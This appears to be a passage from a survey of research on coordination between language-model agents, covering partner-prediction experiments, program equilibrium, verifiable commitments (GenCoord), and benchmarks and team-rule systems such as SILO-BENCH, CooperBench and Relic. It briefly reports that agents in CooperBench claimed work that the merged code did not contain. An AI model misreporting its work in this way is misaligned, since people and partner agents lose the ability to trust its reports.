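An agent may also need several meetings to learn what its partner can do. In *NestRL* (2026), ProAgent worked with partners that could prepare only some of the recipes, and it had to discover which ones. Its success rate rose from 16% to 46% over repeated episodes with the same partner. When every partner could prepare every recipe, ProAgent did well from the start because it could choose a recipe and let its partner follow. The factory and the supplier could also have one choose and the other follow if either company can accept any day the other proposes.

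GPT-5.4 found it harder to infer what an opponent predicted than to act on that prediction. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), it played hide-and-seek with two hiding places against algorithms that learned from its moves. The researchers had the algorithms' code, so they knew exactly what each one predicted the model would do next. GPT-5.4 chose the better move in 66.7% of 54 recorded decisions when it relied on its own estimate of that prediction, and in 96.3% when the researchers supplied the true value. In a larger test, its estimates were less accurate than guessing the same value every time.

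Hide-and-seek and the cooking task make different demands, so this result need not contradict the cooking results. To act on a good prediction, an agent in hide-and-seek has to pick one of two places, while an agent in the kitchen has to notice that a plan already under way no longer makes sense. Poor estimates also matter less in hide-and-seek, since forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same move. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood its opponent, as Xie and colleagues caution.

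Asking agents to predict their partners' actions can make them less successful. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,000 tasks in which two agents tidied a simulated home without talking to each other. The amount of shared information varied. When each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own, the success rate fell in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. The researchers suspect that agents skipped jobs because they wrongly expected their partner to do them. With all four models, agents wasted less effort when they could see what a partner in the same room was doing. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of unnecessary work fell from 38.2% to 28.1%.

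Both agents in each pair ran the same model, and an agent running a different model would probably be harder to predict. A test can also easily overstate foresight by giving credit for predicting an action that the partner has already begun. When the researchers stopped giving that credit, accuracy in naming the type of action fell by more than a third.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) found that prompting models to predict their opponent raised their payoffs in an inspection game. Of the three models tested, only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, and Gemini did worse. The prompt must therefore have helped at least some models in another way, perhaps by making them consider more options.

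The most encouraging results come from a game in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), in which two models must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. One word suits the first player's profession, one suits the second's, one loosely suits both, and one is a common word unrelated to either. Suppose a chef knows that the other player is a gardener, but the gardener knows nothing about the chef except that the chef knows this. The chef should choose the gardening word, and the gardener should expect that.

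Gemini 3.1 Pro chose as the researchers expected in nearly every game of this kind, while most of the other 13 models did so in only 20% to 30%. When neither player knew the other's profession, both should have chosen the unrelated word, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled to do this unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew. Each model appears to have played only with copies of itself, so the results do not show whether Gemini could do the same with another developer's model.

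Training might help agents work out what unfamiliar partners intend. *ToM2Vec* (2026) trains a model to predict the internal states of a copy of itself. This is meant to represent several possible plans at once, whereas a written description tends to settle on one. The paper reports that the training also helps with other partner models, including a stronger one whose internal states were not available.

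### Reading the partner's program

Software agents have an option that people lack, because one program can read another. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how this can produce cooperation even between selfish strangers who meet only once. Suppose each company can give the other its true free days or a list that leaves out the inconvenient ones. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

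| Points (factory, supplier) | Supplier honest | Supplier conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Factory honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Factory conceals | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The factory and the supplier each gain by concealing, whatever the other does, so in an ordinary single meeting both conceal and get 1 point each. Suppose instead that each company submits a program that can read the other's text before choosing. Both submit this one: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, be honest. Otherwise, conceal." The texts match, so both are honest and get 3 points each. A company that submits anything else faces a partner that conceals, so it gets at most 1 point. The two programs therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

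Separately built agents would almost never have identical program texts. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a less fragile program in 2019. With a small probability ε, it is honest without checking. Otherwise, it simulates how the partner's program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, their simulations nest, but each level has a chance ε of stopping, so the chain ends with probability 1 and both programs are honest. If ε is below one half, a program that always conceals earns 1 + 4ε on average against this one, which is less than the 3 it would earn if both were honest.

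Programs can also reveal private information only if the partner's program meets certain conditions. The buyer's agent could disclose that the factory runs out of parts on Saturday, but only if the supplier's program would use this to give the order priority and would not raise the price. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022), by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, studies such programs and proves that, under suitable conditions, they can reach fully efficient agreements without a mediator. This result is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which assumes that neither side can prove its private figures.

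These results are difficult to apply to language models. A language-model agent's code mostly loads a neural network and passes messages to it, while the agent's behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters. Nobody can yet read those parameters as a set of rules or prove how a large model will respond to every message. An agent could run a copy of its partner instead of trying to understand it, but the partner's supplier would have to hand over its model and confidential instructions, and the copy might answer differently from the original. An enclave can prove which model is running, but not how that model will behave.

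A company could instead put the promise in a short, ordinary program around the model. The supplier's model would still negotiate freely, but the program would block any price increase once the supplier had received the deadline. The buyer's agent could verify the promise by reading the program, provided that an enclave or something similar proved that the supplier was running it and that the model had no other way to change the price.

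### Exchanging work instead of descriptions

In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to two agents in the game Minecraft. Each message is an executable list of the steps the sender will take and the steps it asks its partner to take. The agents do not try to infer each other's plans or explain their own in prose.

In one task, agent A knows that a customer has ordered a crafting table, and agent B knows which of them is supposed to build it. A proposes to hand over planks that B will turn into a table. If the rules assign the building to A, B's software replies with a counteroffer, and A changes its proposal to deliver a finished table. Ordinary code then checks that both sides name the same items, quantities and actors, and that no step depends on itself. If the plans match, they become two commitments:

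- A owes B the handover, without further conditions.
- B owes A the remaining work, once the software has verified that B received the items.

B therefore owes nothing if the planks never arrive. The software checks each commitment against the agents' inventories and the chests in the game. This avoids the trouble with FIPA's message definitions, which depended on knowing what the agents believed. The checks would also expose promises like those in CooperBench, where agents reported work that the merged code did not contain.

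Agents using these messages completed 768 of 768 trials, and agents using ordinary dialogue on the same DeepSeek model completed 766. Success rates were nearly the same, but dialogue required 2.8 times as much generated text, and agents took an average of 6.2 seconds to reach a commitment, against 4.3 seconds with GenCoord. With a much smaller model trained for the task, both methods completed all 128 test tasks, and GenCoord cut the median time from 7.1 to 2.3 seconds. Committing to several steps at once raised success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 91.3% to 98.1%.

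In another experiment, researchers deliberately gave agents the wrong information about who should build the table. In 480 trials, the agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled every one, but never completed the original task. A commitment makes a partner's next steps predictable but does not ensure that they are the right ones. In the delivery example, both agents could keep their commitments and still bring the wrong pallet.

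The conditions were also easier than those that separately built agents face. Both agents used the same library of skills, messages always arrived, the surroundings did not change, and the work in each task could be divided in only two ways. The agents also had no conflicting interests, whereas a supplier that commits to a deal and later gets a better offer could still break its commitment. Software that detects the breach does not by itself make the supplier pay for it.

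### Measuring prediction and success together

None of these studies measures both how well agents from different developers predict each other at a first meeting and how much those predictions improve the joint result. *ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) reports accuracy and reward for language models that classify unseen teammates in a cooking game, but the accuracy is for recognising types of teammate. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests a more general measure, in which agents bet on what others will do next and a monitor compares the bets with what happens.

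An agent's success rate may not show whether it understood what its partner intended. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models with a scripted teammate, using only tasks that each model could solve alone. When the teammate pressed for a larger share and threatened to leave, the leading models reached the best overall deal only 14% of the time. The models were not asked what the teammate would do, so it is unclear whether they believed an empty threat or saw through it and gave in anyway.

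A better experiment would pair agents from different developers and run the same tasks in four versions. In the first, the agents act without a forecast. In the second, each agent states a probability for its partner's next action before choosing its own. In the third, the researchers supply an accurate forecast, which they could get by running the partner many times from the same position. In the fourth, they supply a false one, to check that agents respond to the content of a forecast and not just to its presence. Some partners should behave in ways that no developer had listed in advance, and others should change their plans halfway through.

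If accurate forecasts greatly improved joint success, the agents' main weakness would be inferring what their partners intend, and better models of partners would be worth building. If accurate forecasts didn't help, agents would need to get better at revising their own plans. A fifth version could let the agents exchange commitments. If that worked as well as an accurate forecast, agents would have little need to infer intentions in tasks where both sides can name the steps in advance and neither gains by breaking a commitment.

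## Do stronger models and better team rules remove the coordination gap?

In 2025, most models did much worse in pairs than alone, but gpt-5 showed almost no such coordination gap in the mazes. Some researchers therefore expect the gap to close as models improve. Others think that even good models need shared workspaces and team rules, which a group adopts for itself to settle matters such as who reviews a change. A more pessimistic view is that workspaces and rules work inside one company's team but do little for separately built agents, because nobody can set up a workspace or enforce rules for all of them.

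### Having the facts and missing the answer

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 computing tasks. Each agent gets an equal share of the data, and a run succeeds only if every agent submits the correct answer. The tasks are grouped into three levels by how much communication they need. To find the largest number overall, each agent can send the largest number in its share to one collector. To compute running totals, each agent mainly needs a result from its neighbour. To sort all the numbers, every agent may have to exchange data with every other.

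In 1,620 runs, the researchers tested three open models with six team sizes and three ways of communicating. All the agents in a team used the same model.

| Success rate | One collector | Neighbours | All-to-all | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.0% | 35.1% | 11.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.4% | 14.5% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.7% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 8.2% |

DeepSeek's average fell from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with a hundred. Part of this fall came from the amount of data rather than from coordination, because larger teams had more data to process in total. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate when working alone on the all-to-all tasks fell from 80% with two agents' worth of data to 10% with a hundred agents' worth. A fairer comparison is between each team and a single agent with the same data. By that comparison, splitting the all-to-all tasks reduced GPT-OSS-120B's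 success rate by about half with two agents and to zero with fifty.

Many teams failed even though the agents that needed the facts had received them. Liu and colleagues classified the logs of about 300 runs. In 29% of runs, or more than half of those that failed, an agent had received all the data but still computed the wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. In 37% of runs, an agent submitted its answer too early, in one case after contacting only 28 of 100 agents.

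A shared workspace did not help by itself. DeepSeek agents succeeded in 40.4% of runs when they broadcast messages to the whole team, but in only 31.5% when they communicated through shared files. For the other two models, shared files worked better than broadcasting but worse than direct messages.

All three models date from 2025, so these results are most useful as a baseline for newer ones.

### What newer models do better

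In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic tested how well groups of its models combine scattered facts. Four agents discuss a decision with two options, such as whom to hire. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knows favour the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time. Groups running on other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts were misleading. Better models can therefore reduce this failure, but only the strongest one tested came close to overcoming it.

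On CooperBench's 652 tasks, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 was 42% lower in pairs than alone. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports later runs of the same tasks with GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 55.5% alone and 50.5% in pairs, a relative fall of only 9%. The newer pairs also worked through git, a system for sharing and merging code, so the stronger model may not account for all of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.6, also a 2026 model, still did much worse in pairs, solving 13 of a sample of 47 tasks compared with 26 alone.

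Agents can also reduce conflicts by working on separate files. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 copies of a model spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Teams of 80 running on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes, but merged few of them into the game, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. All the games were bad. Assigning roles in the prompt, or naming one agent chief executive, made little difference.

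The strongest models also seem to cope fairly well with slightly larger teams. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 897 simulated household tasks for two to four agents, such as preparing food with a single knife. GPT-5.6-sol completed 84.8% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 78.5%, and both rates stayed fairly steady as teams grew. The completion rate of the small model InternVL3.5-8B fell from 16.9% with two agents to 7.7% with four.

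In that test, however, one model received every agent's observations and chose every agent's actions, so the test measured how well a model plans for a team, which is easier than coordinating with other agents. On a smaller set of tasks, four models averaged 48.0% with this central planning. They averaged 36.7% when each agent planned for itself without communicating, and 39.6% when the agents could send messages, so messages recovered only about a quarter of the loss. The factory and its supplier have no central planner, so the lower figures are more relevant to them.

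Nor does skill at working alone guarantee skill at working together. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, created ALEM, a survival game in which three agents gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some jobs need several agents to act at the same moment. In others, one agent must finish what another started within a few turns. These were some of the scores at the hardest setting, as shares of the points available:

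| Team | Ordinary tasks | Joint tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Three copies of GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Three copies of Gemma-4-26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% |

GPT-5.4 scored twice as high as the much smaller Gemma model on ordinary tasks, but less than half as high on joint tasks. Gemini matched agents that had trained on the game for a billion steps, and came close to the human team on joint tasks, although the people stopped after 455 of a possible 10,000 steps. The ALEM experiments did not vary team size, so they provide no evidence about how models cope as teams grow.

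Gemini's score on joint tasks fell from 17.5% to 5.3% without messages and to 9.7% with minimal reasoning. More reasoning does not reliably help in zero-shot tests such as those of Hayler and colleagues, perhaps because the agents often cannot share their conclusions. In ALEM, when Gemini's reasoning contained a plan, its notes or messages also contained one 89% of the time.

### Turning a repeated failure into a rule

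Better team rules can also close the gap. In CooperBench, two GPT-5.5 agents succeeded in 61.8% of tasks when one led the other and both used a shared task list, compared with 55.5% for a single agent. Du and colleagues' system, Relic, goes further by letting agents make their own rules, which software then enforces.

An agent that notices a recurring problem can propose a rule, citing evidence and naming who must follow it. The software checks the evidence and confirms that it can apply the rule. If the proposal is approved, the software uses the rule to decide which work has priority and which changes to block. The agents can later amend or retire the rule.

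In one run, agents kept changing interfaces, the parts of a program that other parts depend on, without proper checks. At step 12, one agent proposed that anyone changing an interface must compare it with the written specification and supply current test results. The team adopted the rule at step 21, and the software first enforced it at step 26. By the end of the run, at step 336, it had enforced the rule 211 times across 12 sets of changes, 11 of which eventually became part of the shared program.

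To test whether such rules help in general, the researchers had teams of eight agents work on ten software projects with three models. Teams that could make rules fully met 19.8% of the requirements, compared with 14.1% for otherwise identical teams that could not, but they used about 70% more tokens. The improvement is real but modest, since about four fifths of the requirements were still not fully met.

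Much of the benefit came from enforcement. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.6, teams met 22.2% of the requirements when the software enforced their rules and 15.0% when the rules existed only as text. Enforcement also seemed to help agents that had no part in making the rules. New teams on new projects achieved these results:

| What the new members received | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% |
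| Written rules | 34.6% |
| The same rules, enforced by software | 41.2% |

The 95% confidence interval for the advantage of enforced over written rules runs from 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points, so the advantage could be large or negligible. A benefit from enforcement is plausible, though, because agents in CooperBench often broke their written promises.

### How much of Relic's lead comes from its rules?

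Relic solved 371 of 469 CooperBench tasks (79.1%), compared with 277 (59.1%) for the best earlier system in which two agents work as equals. But Relic ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the earlier system on GPT-5.5, so the 20-point lead reflects a difference in models as well as methods.

Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks because they judged the official tests unfair. In one case, the instructions named a setting "compress" but the test checked for "compression". Many of these objections are reasonable, but the exclusions increased Relic's lead. Relic passed 21 of the excluded tasks, while the GPT-5.5 pairs passed 52. On the 616 tasks for which Relic had an official result, it scored 63.0% and the GPT-5.5 pairs scored 51.5%. The GPT-5.5 team with a leader scored 63.5%.

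A fairer comparison uses Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. On 47 tasks, a single agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13 and a Relic pair solved 28. The two-task difference between the Relic pair and the single agent is compatible with Relic being somewhat better or somewhat worse. Even if their results differed on only two tasks, both would go the same way by chance half the time.

The difference of 15 between Relic and the ordinary pair is much stronger evidence. Even in the least favourable case, where the two systems solved entirely different tasks, chance would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time. Relic therefore recovered most or all of what this model lost by working in a pair.

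It is less clear that the rules were responsible. Relic also gave the two agents a shared main version of the program, made them review each other's changes and had both approve the final result. The CooperBench comparison did not test Relic with these features but without rule-making. The cause hardly matters to a company that only wants its own agents to work together. It matters more for separately built agents, which might be able to adopt some of these practices but not all. The supplier could agree to a rule that both agents must confirm the meaning of "Thursday", but the factory could not install software in the supplier's system to enforce it.

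### A thousand agents with one owner

The most impressive agent teams of 2026 each came from a single developer. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system. Google (2026) reported that teams of Gemini 3.7 Flash agents had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more than a thousand Claude agents built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days.

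Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows how quickly such teams have improved. In September, dozens of agents needed 11 days, a researcher's direction and a purpose-built platform to complete the proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents with a newer model finished in 28.7 hours without a special platform or a researcher directing them. They used a third as many tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long.

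The second team did have a head start. Anthropic gave it a list of 59 intermediate results to prove on the way to the theorem, as well as 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. Anthropic also appointed one agent as lead and supplied a shared database, but left the lead to decide how to use these resources.

*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) recounts that within ten minutes the lead set up five database tables for assigning tasks, publishing plans, sharing notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. The lead began with 16 or 17 agents on each statement. After about 27 minutes, it set aside 47 statements that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved almost everyone to ten easier ones. Later it put about 750 agents on the hardest remaining result, which they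 broke into 2,418 subtasks and proved 28.4 hours into the run.

This is good evidence that a capable model can devise its own team rules, at least when the work divides cleanly and everyone is on the same side. The Fermat agents had several advantages that the delivery agents lack:

| The Fermat agents | The buyer's and supplier's agents |
|---|---|
| All ran on one model | Run on models from different developers |
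| Worked towards one goal for one owner | Serve companies that disagree about the price |
| Had a lead that could reassign work | Have nobody with authority over both |
| Shared a database and a code repository | Keep separate records and exchange messages |
| Had no reason to hide anything from each other | Have price limits and other secrets to protect |
| Had software that checked every proof | Have no common test of whether the terms are right |

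Shared training may be another advantage. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and encourages them to achieve objectives together. In September, 10,000 of the company's agents together solved a famous mathematical problem within days. This supports the CooperBench researchers' view that developers can train agents to coordinate. But agents that train with similar agents may learn habits that others don't share, as self-play agents did in Hanabi. An agent trained with trustworthy teammates might also be easier for another company's agent to exploit.

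### When the agents serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tests a setting closer to one where agents have separate owners. Several simulated users each had their own agent, and the agents shared a resource, such as a budget or a group food order. The study covered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments. In all four, the group of agents did worse than a single agent serving everyone.

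Team rules helped here too, but different tasks needed different rules. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clear priorities improved the results. For group food orders, preventing agents from placing an order until they had read their messages helped. A delivery platform could impose that rule on every agent that uses it, regardless of which company made the agent. Two companies dealing directly would first have to agree on the rule and on who enforces it. They often can't share a single agent either, because it would know both sides' secrets.

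Mixing different models may further weaken coordination. Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed teams in ALEM, each combining three models, and compared each team's score with the average its models got when playing with copies of themselves. All six teams did worse on joint tasks, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although five did better on ordinary tasks.

The three teams made up entirely of Google's Gemini and Gemma models lost 3.8 points on average, while the three that combined developers lost 2.7, so the results do not support the conclusion that agents from different developers coordinate badly. The average of the three models' scores may also be too high a standard, because one weak agent can spoil a job that needs all three to act at once, however well their conventions match. With only six teams, and only 10 or 20 games for each, these results are suggestive at best.

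To find out whether the gap is closing for separately built agents, researchers would have to give the same tasks to successive generations of models under four conditions:

| Who does the work | What a lower score than in the row above would measure |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the data | |
| Two copies of one model, free to share their data | The cost of splitting the work |
| Models from two developers, free to share their data | The cost of separate development |
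| Models from two developers, each with data it must protect | The cost of confidentiality |

Most evidence of progress concerns the performance lost when agents split the work, and this loss fell sharply between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Evidence about agents from different developers is limited to a few experiments, such as the mixed mazes of 2025 and the ALEM teams, and none of them repeated the same tasks across model generations. None of these studies compares mixed-developer pairs with and without data to protect, so it remains unknown whether newer models reduce the performance lost when agents have data to protect.
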